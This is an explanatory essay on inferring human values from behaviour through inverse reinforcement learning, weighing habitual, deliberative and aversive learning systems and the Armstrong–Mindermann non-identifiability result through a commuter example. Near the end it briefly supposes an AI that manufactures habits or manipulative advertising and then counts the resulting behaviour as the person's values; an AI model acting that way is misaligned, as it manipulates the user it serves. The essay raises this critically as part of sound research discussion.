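# Which human learning system should count when values are inferred from behaviour

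## What is reward inference, and which learning systems produce a person's choices?

Reward inference means working out what a person values from what the person does. Its standard technical form is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers then use that function as a formal stand-in for the person's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the field to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000.

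Reward inference is useful because people can often do a thing well without being able to write down what makes it good. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey inverse reinforcement learning alongside dynamic discrete choice, its older counterpart in economics. They repeat a remark by Paul Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward would train a robot to scramble an egg. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

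A program could instead copy the recorded choices, but copying them helps little on a road that nobody in the record has driven. A reward function still applies there. Economists rely on the same advantage. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners from a period when the high tax on new cars hardly varied, then used those preferences to compute how the car market would respond to other tax rates.

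### From "she did this" to "she values that"

A state is the situation a person is in, such as sitting at a junction at eight in the morning, and an action is something the person can do there. The reward function gives each action in each state a number, r(s, a). The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor. This factor is between 0 and 1 because later rewards count for less. Suppose a dental check-up has a reward of −2 today and leads to a state worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. A person may therefore choose the check-up without enjoying it, so an observer should not infer from the visit that its immediate reward is positive.

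The observer sees states and actions and never sees rewards. To get from one to the other, the observer has to assume something about the planner, meaning whatever process turns a reward function into behaviour, including all its errors and shortcuts. The simplest assumption is a perfect planner that always takes the action with the highest value. It fails the first time a real person does two different things in the same situation. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the usual form:

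P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses higher-value actions. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

With two options the formula is easy to invert. Divide the probability of A by the probability of B, take the natural logarithm, and what remains is

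Q(A) − Q(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A) / P(B))

A driver chooses the coast road on 73 mornings out of 100 and the motorway on the other 27. The ratio is about 2.7 and its logarithm is about 1, so at β = 1 the coast road is worth about 1 unit more to this driver than the motorway. An even split would have given a difference of 0, a 90 per cent share for the coast road 2.2, and a 99 per cent share 4.6. At β = 2, the same 73 mornings imply a difference of about a half. The choices determine only the difference between the two values, so values of 1 and 0 fit the record as well as 101 and 100. To infer rewards from these values, the observer also needs to know where each road leads.

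Researchers disagree about how to explain the 27 motorway mornings. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula by different routes. In the economists' version, the driver always takes the best option, but the choices look random because the observer can't see some of the driver's reasons, such as an errand or a bad night's sleep. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the variation as decision noise, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that the standard methods do this. On this second view, some of the motorway mornings were mistakes, whereas on the first the motorway was the right choice every time. An observer can't tell which view is correct from the 73 and the 27 alone.

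According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current algorithms assume either optimal behaviour or one of two noisy versions of it. All three assumptions give the person a single set of values. Psychology and neuroscience suggest that several learning systems produce a person's choices.

### Three systems behind one choice

Researchers who study learning commonly distinguish habitual, deliberative and aversive systems, though they dispute how separate the three are. The systems differ in what they learn from, what they store and why they change.

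The habitual system repeats what was done or rewarded before in a situation, without considering what the action would lead to now. After each action, it compares the result with what it expected and moves a stored estimate slightly towards the result. This estimate, called a cached value, is a single number for how rewarding the action has been in that situation. Suppose the cached value is 10 and each correction covers a tenth of the gap. If the action stops producing any reward, the value falls to 9 after one attempt, 8.1 after two, and about 4.8 after seven. News that the reward has stopped does not speed this up because, as Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, the cached value sums everything that used to follow the action, and the system keeps no breakdown from which to subtract the part that has changed. The advantage is that acting on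 a cached value takes almost no effort.

The deliberative system, also called model-based or goal-directed, picks actions by picturing their consequences. It stores what it has learned about which actions lead to which situations, along with what each outcome is worth. When either kind of information changes, its choices change too, even if the person has only heard about the change. A driver who learns that a road is blocked can plan another way home before setting out. Planning is slow, gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches, and needs attention. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has moved house and can plan the new route home, but who takes the turn to the old address while chatting to a friend.

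*The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan in which the two systems choose differently. An animal has learned to press a lever to get cheese. Then someone poisons the cheese. The deliberative system works forward from lever to cheese to poison, and stops pressing. The habitual system has only a high cached value for pressing, with no record that pressing was for cheese, so it keeps pressing until bad results lower that value.

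Experimenters have turned this idea into a standard procedure, the revaluation test. They change what an outcome is worth, or what leads to it, and check whether behaviour changes before the subject has tried the action again. In the version that Drummond and Niv describe, rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let the rats eat the food and inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. When the rats get the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so they cannot learn anything new about the results of pressing. Rats with moderate training press much less than before, while rats with long training keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

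People have shown both patterns. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews a study in which Valentin and colleagues taught volunteers two actions that earned different foods, then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more. The volunteers cut back on the action that earned that food and kept up the other. Tricomi and colleagues compared a briefly trained group with an extensively trained one, and only the briefly trained group responded to the loss of the food's value. These simple laboratory actions for food differ from the way people handle their post or their phone, but they show that an action that looks the same from outside can depend on its outcome in one person and not in another.

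The system that controls behaviour can even change within a few seconds. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less, as Drummond and Niv report. One explanation is that planning works better close to the outcome, which leaves the earlier steps to habit. An observer labelling behaviour as habitual would therefore have to label each step separately.

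The aversive system produces automatic withdrawal or inhibition in response to threat, harm or disgust. It is one half of what psychologists call Pavlovian control, and the other half is automatic approach to attractive things. Its simplest relative is the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli) describes how Pavlovian learning builds on such reflexes. An animal learns which cues come before harm and begins to avoid them in advance. The system learns to predict threats from cues, but the response itself is mostly not learned. *Values and actions in aversion* (Dayan and Seymour, 2009) attributes the response to evolution and describes such responses as powerful but inflexible.

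Pavlovian responses are inflexible in a particular way. A cue triggers the response whether or not responding does any good, so discovering that withdrawal is useless does little to stop it. But a change in what the cue predicts, or in the state of the body, can stop it. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) discusses an experiment in which Robinson and Berridge repeatedly presented rats with a lever and then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. The rats came to shrink from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave them injections that mimic salt deprivation, a state these rats had never known. The next time the rats saw the lever, before tasting any salt, they approached it and nibbled it. Nibbling got them nothing, since the lever was not salty and had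 never delivered salt. The response changed at once in a revaluation test even though it did not depend on whether it achieved anything, so passing the test does not prove that a subject has deliberated.

All three systems can influence the same decision. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes computational accounts that add up the value each system gives to an action and put the total through the same exponential formula as before. Suppose someone is putting off a dreaded phone call. Deliberation favours calling by 2 units, habit is neutral, and aversion counts against calling by 3. The total is −1, and at β = 1 the person makes the call about 27 per cent of the time. An observer who inverts the formula will correctly compute that not calling is ahead by 1, and may report that the person would rather not call, even though the person's deliberation favours calling. The inversion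 recovers only the total, and behaviour alone may not reveal how much each system contributed.

Aversion can also affect deliberation itself. Crockett describes a "pruning" effect, in which people stop following a line of thought when it reaches something unpleasant, even if something good lies further along. For example, someone who stops at the thought of an awkward conversation doesn't go on to picture the relief afterwards.

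### Ana and her assistant

Ana takes the train to work, and whenever she sits down she opens a news app. She leaves emails from her clinic unopened. On a quiet Sunday, when a friend asks, she says she wants to read novels and look after her health. An assistant program with access to her devices has a record of all this and must infer what she values to decide what to show her on Monday morning.

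*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) presents one such system, which turns screenshots and other traces of computer use into statements about the user's beliefs and preferences, each with a degree of confidence. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes another, Dawn, which was designed to infer the motives behind recorded actions and observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days each. The instructions for a third assistant, printed in *Deep Personalization* (2026), include a rule about how to weigh repetition as evidence, and it bears directly on Ana's news app: "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference."

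Without any such rule, noisy rationality assigns a larger value difference to a choice the more regular it is, and for a choice without exceptions the difference has no upper limit unless the designers build one in. Ana would appear to value the news much more than anything else she could do on a train, and to want just as strongly not to hear from her clinic.

Ana's behaviour can also be described in terms of the three systems. Sitting down on the train may be a cue that triggers a habit. The clinic's name on an envelope icon may predict bad news and trigger withdrawal, even though leaving a letter closed doesn't change what is in it. On Sunday, with neither cue present, Ana may be picturing what her life would be like if she read more and kept her appointments. None of this is certain from the record. She may open the app because she wants to know what happened overnight, rather than out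 of habit. A revaluation test would help to find out, by checking whether she still opened it the next time she sat down after she had lost interest in the news or the app had filled up with advertisements. What she tells a friend may also partly reflect how she would like to appear.

Even if the assistant knew which system produced each behaviour, it would still have to choose how to respond. It could count the habit as evidence that Ana values the news, and have the headlines ready when she sits down. It could treat her avoidance of the letters as a constraint on what it may do, one that no benefit to her health can outweigh, and keep the letters out of her way. Or it could treat what she said on Sunday as the authority on her values, and offer her a novel on the train and the clinic's letters when she gets home.

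## Do the systems hold different values, or estimate the same values differently?

Ana's habit is to open the news app, but her Sunday plan is to read a novel. How her assistant should respond depends on whether the two learning systems behind these choices hold different values or estimate the same values differently.

Suppose that, when she sits down on the train, the habitual system's value for opening the app is 6 and the deliberative system's is 2. Both numbers could be estimates of one quantity, the value Q of opening the app under a single reward function that belongs to Ana as a whole:

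habitual estimate = Q + error of habit

deliberative estimate = Q + error of deliberation

The two errors then differ by 4, so at least one estimate is wrong. Evidence can help determine which is closer to Q. It might show that the stored value dates from a year when the app was better, or that on Sunday Ana forgot how often the morning headlines help her at work.

The numbers could also come from different reward functions. Six might be the correct value under a reward that counts Ana's relief from boredom, and 2 under one that counts what she learns. Neither number would then be a mistake, and further facts about the app would not make them agree. Choosing between them would require a judgement about what matters in Ana's life.

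The first account is the one-reward view, and the second is the several-rewards view. Both depend on the assumption that a habit stores a value, but some researchers deny that it does.

### One reward, two estimates

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) worked out the one-reward view in detail in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They proposed that both systems are "pursuing identical rational ends" and that each is more accurate in some circumstances than in others. Some economists had instead described a rational planner whose work impulsive or emotional processes disrupt.

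In their model, Q is the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward. Each step of the deliberative system's search adds computational noise. The habitual system looks up cached values, which adds almost no noise, but those values improve slowly because it corrects each one towards the cached value of the next situation, which may also be wrong. Each system has an estimate of Q and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the model puts the estimate with the smaller variance into the exponential formula for choice.

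Suppose the habit system estimates the value of a lever press at 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and the deliberative system estimates it at 0.5 with a variance of 0.02. The model uses only 0.8, the estimate with the lower variance. Daw and colleagues also mention the alternative of averaging the estimates, weighted by certainty. If each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance, the average is 0.7.

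In the simulations, the deliberative system's estimates were more certain early in training, because a single new experience immediately affects its estimates for every step of the plan. After long training, the habitual system's estimates became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not for reaching into the food tray, which is one step away. When the simulated animal had two actions that each earned a different food, it had less experience of each, and the deliberative system's estimates remained more certain throughout. Real rats show the same pattern, although there is less evidence about the food tray.

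A small variance does not guarantee a correct estimate. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that now makes it ill has a stored value with low variance that is nevertheless wrong. Dayan and Berridge note that when an animal's needs change, its cached values reflect neither the new worth of the outcome nor the new uncertainty about it. So the one-reward view does not imply that whichever system took control was right. As Drummond and Niv put it, "Neither system is the devil and neither is irrational", and the one-reward view does not favour deliberation in general either.

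*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reward inference. Standard methods assume that people add up reward over the whole future. The paper's model, SC-AIRL, contains several planners, each of which adds up reward over a different number of steps. Beyond its last step, each planner uses a learned estimate of everything that follows, much like a cached value. A router weights the planners according to the situation, and all the planners share one reward function.

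The researchers fitted the model to 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, then tested it on road layouts and traffic not used in the fitting. On the pedestrian task, its top prediction matched the person's action 64.7 per cent of the time, against 54.9 per cent for the standard method. On the highway task, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent.

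These gains support the idea that people look ahead by different distances at different moments. They provide little evidence about whether people have one reward, because SC-AIRL is built on that assumption. Kim and colleagues justify the assumption with an experiment by Keramati and colleagues, in which a mixture of planning depths over the same reward fitted people's choices better than any single strategy. None of the seven models that Kim and colleagues compared with SC-AIRL gave different planners different rewards. A program that copied the recorded actions, with no reward function, did better than SC-AIRL on both tasks, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. The games were also scored. In the road-crossing game, participants earned points for moving forward and lost them for collisions, so they had little occasion to want two things at once.

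Assuming a single reward also affects how the model interprets behaviour. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten types of road situation the researchers examined, yet participants stood still more often in six of them, and SC-AIRL's combined planners did so in four. In a one-reward model, such gaps have to come from planning, for instance from foreseeing a collision two steps later. If a participant froze at the kerb out of fear, the model could record this only as a lower reward for walking or as a different planning depth. Inferred depth varied less in people who scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire, but the correlation (about −0.3) was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how well people did in the game.

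### Wanting without liking

The best-known evidence for more than one reward comes from addiction. People with an addiction often keep seeking a drug that they no longer enjoy much. The psychologist Kent Berridge and others explain this by separating "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. *Liking as an early and editable draft of long run affective value* (2022) links wanting to robust dopamine pathways between the midbrain and the striatum, a region deep in the brain. It adds that neuroeconomists distinguish several kinds of utility, which can all diverge. Decision utility is close to wanting, hedonic utility is close to liking, and predicted utility is how much a person expects to like the outcome.

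*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) presents a model of "irrational wanting", in which someone wants a reward intensely while knowing that it will not be worth it. The model adjusts a cue's stored value by a factor, kappa, that depends on the present state of the brain and body. In the simplest case, kappa multiplies the stored value. Suppose a bar sign has a stored value of 4 for a drinker, and stress raises kappa from 1 to 3. The strength of the sign's pull rises from 4 to 12, although the drinker has learned nothing new and may still correctly predict that the evening will be worth 2.

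Animals show a similar split. Dayan and Berridge discuss an experiment in which Holland trained rats for a long time and then made a food unattractive to them. When a cue for that food appeared, the rats put their heads into the food dish less often than before, but the cue still made them work harder at the action that used to earn the food.

This matters for reward inference because a method that infers values from choices recovers something close to decision utility. Applied to a smoker, it would assign a high value to cigarettes. That would correctly measure how much the smoker wants them but reveal almost nothing about how much the smoker likes them. If liking is what counts, the method measures the wrong quantity, and more observations of the same kind will not correct the error.

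This is not enough to support the several-rewards view, though, because wanting and liking do not correspond to the three learning systems. Cue-triggered wanting is a Pavlovian response, and a deliberating person might be predicting pleasure or something else. The divergence could also arise with a single reward, if a drug or a stressful week distorts the signal that normally tracks how good something will be. *Liking as an early and editable draft of long run affective value* goes further and treats pleasure itself as a provisional estimate of long-run value, so on that account the smoker who goes by liking is still relying on an estimate.

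Feeling torn does not show whether the systems hold different values. Someone who cannot digest milk may be drawn to an ice cream by the thought of its taste and put off by the thought of a stomach ache. One reward function could produce both reactions by scoring sweetness positively and pain negatively. The conflict would then be between two thoughts, each of which leaves out a consequence that the other includes. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, discusses temptation using the same distinctions and calls the conflicts between short-term temptations and long-term goals "putative".

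A person could also have several kinds of reward within one learning system. *Reward Bases*, a computational model from 2024, learns separate values for separate types of reward and weights them by the body's current needs. Suppose a lever predicts 5 units of salt. With a weight of −1 for salt, the lever is worth −5. When the body runs short of salt and the weight changes to +1, the lever is worth 5. The model can therefore explain why salt-deprived rats approached a lever they had previously avoided. It does not give habit and deliberation different rewards, whereas a model that Alexander Peysakhovich has proposed for reward inference does.

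So both views are compatible with a disagreement between two systems, and with a gap between what people choose and what they enjoy. The one-reward view can be tested only when something independent determines what the reward is. In the laboratory, the experimenter does this by handing out food or points. Nothing does this for Ana on the train, so anyone who claims that her habit overvalues the news has to say what standard they are judging its value against.

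### Can researchers tell the systems apart?

Both views also assume that researchers can tell which system produced a response. The evidence for separate systems in rats is fairly good. Daw and colleagues review studies in which researchers damaged the dorsolateral striatum or cut off its dopamine supply. The rats learned to press a lever more or less normally, but even after very long training they stopped pressing when the food lost its value. Rats with damage to a different network, which includes part of the prefrontal cortex, kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, even after only moderate training.

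Researchers rarely have such evidence about people, so they rely on behaviour, especially in the two-step task. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) describes the original form of the task. A person first chooses between options A and B, then reaches one of two second-stage situations, here called the red room and the blue room. Each room offers two more options. Option A usually leads to the red room and option B to the blue room, but each sometimes leads to the other. The chances of a prize in each room drift over time.

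The informative choices are those that follow a rare transition. Suppose a participant picks A, lands unexpectedly in the blue room, and wins. A system that only stores how much reward each action has brought will raise the value of A, so the participant should pick A again. A system that plans will raise the value of the blue room, which B usually leads to, so the participant should switch to B. People typically show some of each pattern, and researchers took this to mean that two systems share control.

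Feher da Silva and Hare challenged this interpretation in 2020, arguing that people in the two-step task mainly plan. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) write in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* that participants often misunderstand such tasks, and that a plan based on a misunderstanding can look like a choice based on a cached value. For example, someone who thinks that a rare transition means the routes have swapped would pick A again after winning in the blue room, because A now seems to lead there. This person is planning with a wrong model of the task, but the standard analysis counts the choice as evidence of habit. According to Melnikoff and Kurdi, people whose misconceptions have been corrected show more planning than the original results suggested.

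They ran three preregistered online experiments, with 2,572 adults in total, to test the related belief that deliberate judgements use planning while automatic reactions use only cached values.

The first, with 751 people, repeated a design that had seemed to confirm the belief. Participants chose between two invented social groups. Choosing one group always produced one shape followed by a gain of 5 points, and choosing the other produced a different shape followed by a loss of 5. Some participants then saw the shapes without the groups, with the gains and losses reversed. Anyone who combined the two lessons could work out that choosing the second group would now gain points.

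The researchers measured automatic preference with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as fast as they can using two keys. People who are quicker when the first group shares a key with pleasant words get a score in favour of that group. As in the earlier research, the reversal left these scores unchanged. But Melnikoff and Kurdi had also asked how moral each group seemed and how warmly people felt towards it, and those answers did not change either. Participants apparently saw the first group as slightly nicer people, and a change in what the shapes did gave them no reason to change their minds. The moral preference was very small, at 0.09 standard deviations. Still, because people's considered feelings had not changed, the test could not show whether automatic reactions would have changed with them.

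The second experiment, with 989 people, replaced the social groups with pinecones and seeds. Participants fed one or the other into a machine that gave a piglet food or water, and the piglet then grew or shrank. The aim was to grow the biggest pig. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that the effects of food and water had swapped, and others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest pig. Neither group used pinecones or seeds again before the test, so no new experience could correct a cached value. Their automatic preference for the item that used to win was still weaker than in the comparison group (0.38), at 0.21 when the effects had swapped and 0.22 when the goal had changed. In a statistical model that separates automatic from controlled contributions to the test, the change appeared in the automatic part.

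The third experiment, with 832 people, used a different measure. Participants saw a picture of a pinecone or a seed for 75 milliseconds, then an abstract painting for 100, and had to judge the painting and ignore the picture. In the comparison group, people called 21 percentage points more of the paintings pleasant after a picture of the winning fuel. The gap was only 3 points in each of the other two groups. When people in those two groups rated the fuels deliberately, they still preferred the old winner by 8 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 29 in the comparison group. In this experiment, quick reactions adjusted to the news more completely than deliberate ratings did.

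These results show that an automatic reaction can take account of a consequence that the person has worked out but not experienced. They do not show that long-standing habits can do so, because participants gave evaluations after 20 rounds of practice, whereas habits are actions that people may have repeated for years. It is also unclear how the consequence comes to affect the reaction. Planning may run automatically, or the deliberative system may rehearse imagined outcomes in spare moments and use them to update the cached values, as a computer architecture called Dyna does.

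Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) report evidence for such an influence in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*. They adapted the two-step task and asked people to rate a feature that had no bearing on the rewards. How the ratings changed after each reward depended on whether the person ought to have taken the chosen action. If planning can change the values that habits rely on, a cached value partly reflects past deliberation. Chemical signals in the brain do not separate the systems cleanly either. Researchers long associated dopamine with cached values, but Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that once rats had eaten their fill, a food cue triggered less dopamine release even before the rats had any new experience of the cue with the food.

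An animal that fails the revaluation test may still be acting on a prediction rather than a habit. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training, the expected outcome may blur from "watermelon" into "something juicy and pleasant", which they call defocusing. Making the watermelon unattractive then leaves the blurred expectation intact, so the animal keeps responding. They compare this with smelling food from a building and feeling hungry without knowing what is cooking. Unlike a cached value, a blurred prediction can still change in response to the right information. For example, someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may lose interest in the smell only in London.

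These findings fit a continuum better than a clean division. A person can plan two or three steps ahead and then use a stored value for whatever lies beyond, as the planners in SC-AIRL do. Daw and colleagues also allowed for this, although they modelled the two systems as strictly separate for simplicity. Most choices would fall somewhere between pure habit, which involves no planning, and pure deliberation, which looks far enough ahead to need no stored value.

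A continuum still assumes that psychologists have picked the right two ends, but there are reasons to doubt this. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever count as model-based by Dayan and Berridge's definition, because the response depended on what the lever predicted and not only on how bad the outcome had been. But Dayan and Berridge also cite work in which animals could still make this kind of change after surgeons had removed the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which does much of the planning. "Model-based" therefore covers both an inborn rule that salt is good when the body lacks it and a commuter's learned map of the railway, though the two have little in common. "Habit", meanwhile, may separate things that belong together. One person walks to the cupboard thinking of the biscuits in it, and another has done so hundreds of times and now goes there without thinking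 of them. The same mechanism may be evaluating a thought in both cases, but only the first person's thought includes the consequence. Knowing which of two systems controlled the behaviour would then be less informative than knowing what the person had in mind.

### What "trust the deliberative system" would mean

On the one-reward view, "trust the deliberative system" is a claim about accuracy, and it is not true in general. The analysis by Daw and colleagues suggests that deliberation should be more accurate when experience is scarce, when the outcome is only one step away, or when something has just changed. Cached values should do better after long experience of a stable situation where the outcome is more steps away. If Ana always boards the third carriage, she may have learned over years of morning trips where the seats are, and her assistant would be unwise to overrule the habit just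 because she can't explain it. Her news app habit is a better candidate for correction if the app's contents have changed since she formed it.

On the several-rewards view, following the same rule means treating the things a person considers when deliberating as the ones that matter. Accuracy figures cannot justify that choice. A designer who adopts the rule has to argue, for example, that what Ana learns on the train matters more than whether she is bored there, and someone else could reasonably disagree.

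Either way, the assistant has to identify which responses are deliberative, and the speed of a response is not a reliable sign. Ana's flinch at the clinic's name is automatic, but it may still depend on what she knows. Suppose a nurse calls to say her results are clear, and Ana doesn't flinch when she sees the clinic's next email. Her earlier flinch then depended on what she knew about her results, which is some reason to count it as evidence about her situation. If she flinches just as much after the call, there is less reason to count it.

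Her slow, thoughtful remarks on Sunday have the opposite problem. When she pictures herself reading novels, her planning has to stop somewhere, and it may stop at "reading a novel is enjoyable", a value she stored at university and has not checked since. An assistant that trusted her deliberation would also be trusting that stored value. It could learn more by checking whether she still wants the novel after three dull ones in a row, and whether she still opens the app on a day when she has already heard the news. These checks would help show which facts affect each response.

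## Can behaviour alone show which system to trust?

Ana's assistant could run such checks for years and learn to predict every tap on her phone, but it would still have to decide whether her news habit expresses something she values or interferes with it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of a person's behaviour does not determine their reward function. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

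### Any reward fits any behaviour

In their framework, a planner p takes in a reward function R and returns a policy π, which is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Such an observer can already predict everything the person would do, so more observation wouldn't help.

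Even so, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, Ana would open the news app whether she loved novels, hated them or cared only about something unrelated, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

The assistant cannot play safe either. Regret measures how far a course of action falls short of the best one under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that every plan has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. If the largest possible regret is 10 units, the assistant's plan has a regret of at least 5 under some reward function, and no observation of Ana can rule that function out.

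Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any behaviour, although nobody would accept them as descriptions of a person:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Ana values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** In each situation, the action Ana actually takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0. Her planner picks the highest immediate reward. She values opening the app, ignoring the clinic and telling a friend that she wants to read novels, each for its own sake.
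- **The negated pair.** The action she takes has a reward of −1, every other action has 0, and her planner picks the lowest reward. Ana always does what she likes least.

All three accounts predict Ana's behaviour perfectly. An assistant that accepted the second would keep her life as it is, while one that accepted the third would try to stop everything she now does.

### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

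When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

Suppose the simplest pair compatible with Ana's behaviour takes a program of 10,000 characters. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for her policy of perhaps 10,050 characters. Another 50 characters can turn the policy into the indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. This absurd pair is then at most 100 characters longer than the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies to the other two absurd pairs.

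Simplicity also barely distinguishes what Ana wants from what she most wants to avoid. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible account of her, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, her behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few characters. But the new reward function is the exact opposite of the old one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of behaviour are errors and how large they are. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of this bias for each person and product, because the policy includes what people pay but not how much of the price is a mistake.

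This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it has a reasonable counterargument. A sensible account of Ana could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, just as the true laws of physics could be the shortest way to generate the events we observe. But that account would be only a few characters shorter than its negation, and switching to another programming language could make the negation shorter.

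Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one in which Ana is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

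### Two accounts of the news app

The same freedom allows two sensible accounts of Ana's habit. Suppose that on the train she opens the news app on 88 per cent of trips and reads a novel on the rest, while at home on Sunday the proportions are reversed. Both accounts below use the exponential formula with β = 1, and for simplicity no choice has later consequences.

| Situation | Account 1: habit in the planner | Account 2: habit in the reward | App chosen, under both |
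|---|---|---|---|
| On the train | Rewards: app 1, novel 3. Habit adds 4 to the app. | Rewards: app 5, novel 3. | 88% |
| At home on Sunday | Rewards: app 1, novel 3. Habit adds 0. | Rewards: app 1, novel 3. | 12% |

In Account 1, Ana values the novel more everywhere, but on the train her planner adds a push towards the app. In Account 2, she values the app more on the train. The totals on the train are 5 and 3 in both cases, and the formula uses only their difference. In general, if H(s, a) is the push that habit gives to action a in situation s, the two accounts make the same predictions whenever

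R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + H(s, a)

Behaviour is also ambiguous when choices have later consequences. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a model that treats a person as noisily rational can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, but the reward it implies need not be the person's own.

Under Account 1, the assistant should offer Ana the novel on the train, and she loses 2 units on each trip she spends on the app. Under Account 2, the assistant should have the headlines ready, and she would lose 2 units if it persuaded her to read the novel.

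A designer could break the tie by requiring that the reward for an activity be the same wherever Ana does it. That would exclude Account 2, but Ana's behaviour gives no reason for the requirement. Some people do prefer short articles on a noisy train and novels on a quiet sofa.

The choice matters even more when someone else has shaped the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting sales that those people really like the products. If the news app's notifications created Ana's habit, the habit is a new value of hers under Account 2, but interferes with the values she already had under Account 1. An assistant that used Account 2 and could create habits might give Ana ones that are easy to satisfy, then count satisfying them as serving her values.

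### What more evidence can and cannot settle

Watching a person in more environments resolves many ordinary ambiguities in reward inference. A driver who always takes the motorway may like the motorway or the town at the end of it. If engineers reroute the motorway to another town, her next trip helps separate the two explanations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the general form of this ambiguity, in which expert behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. For example, moving the reward for reaching a good situation to the step that leads there can leave every choice unchanged.

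New environments don't separate the two accounts of Ana in the same way. If the assistant watches her on a bus, or on a train with no signal, it adds a row to the table, but suitable values of H and R₂ can fill that row in both columns. Limiting how H and R₂ may vary could make the new row informative, but the designer would have to justify those limits.

Evidence about what happens inside a person can show more than behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These two rewards are exact negatives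 of each other, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would also have to establish what its signals represent.

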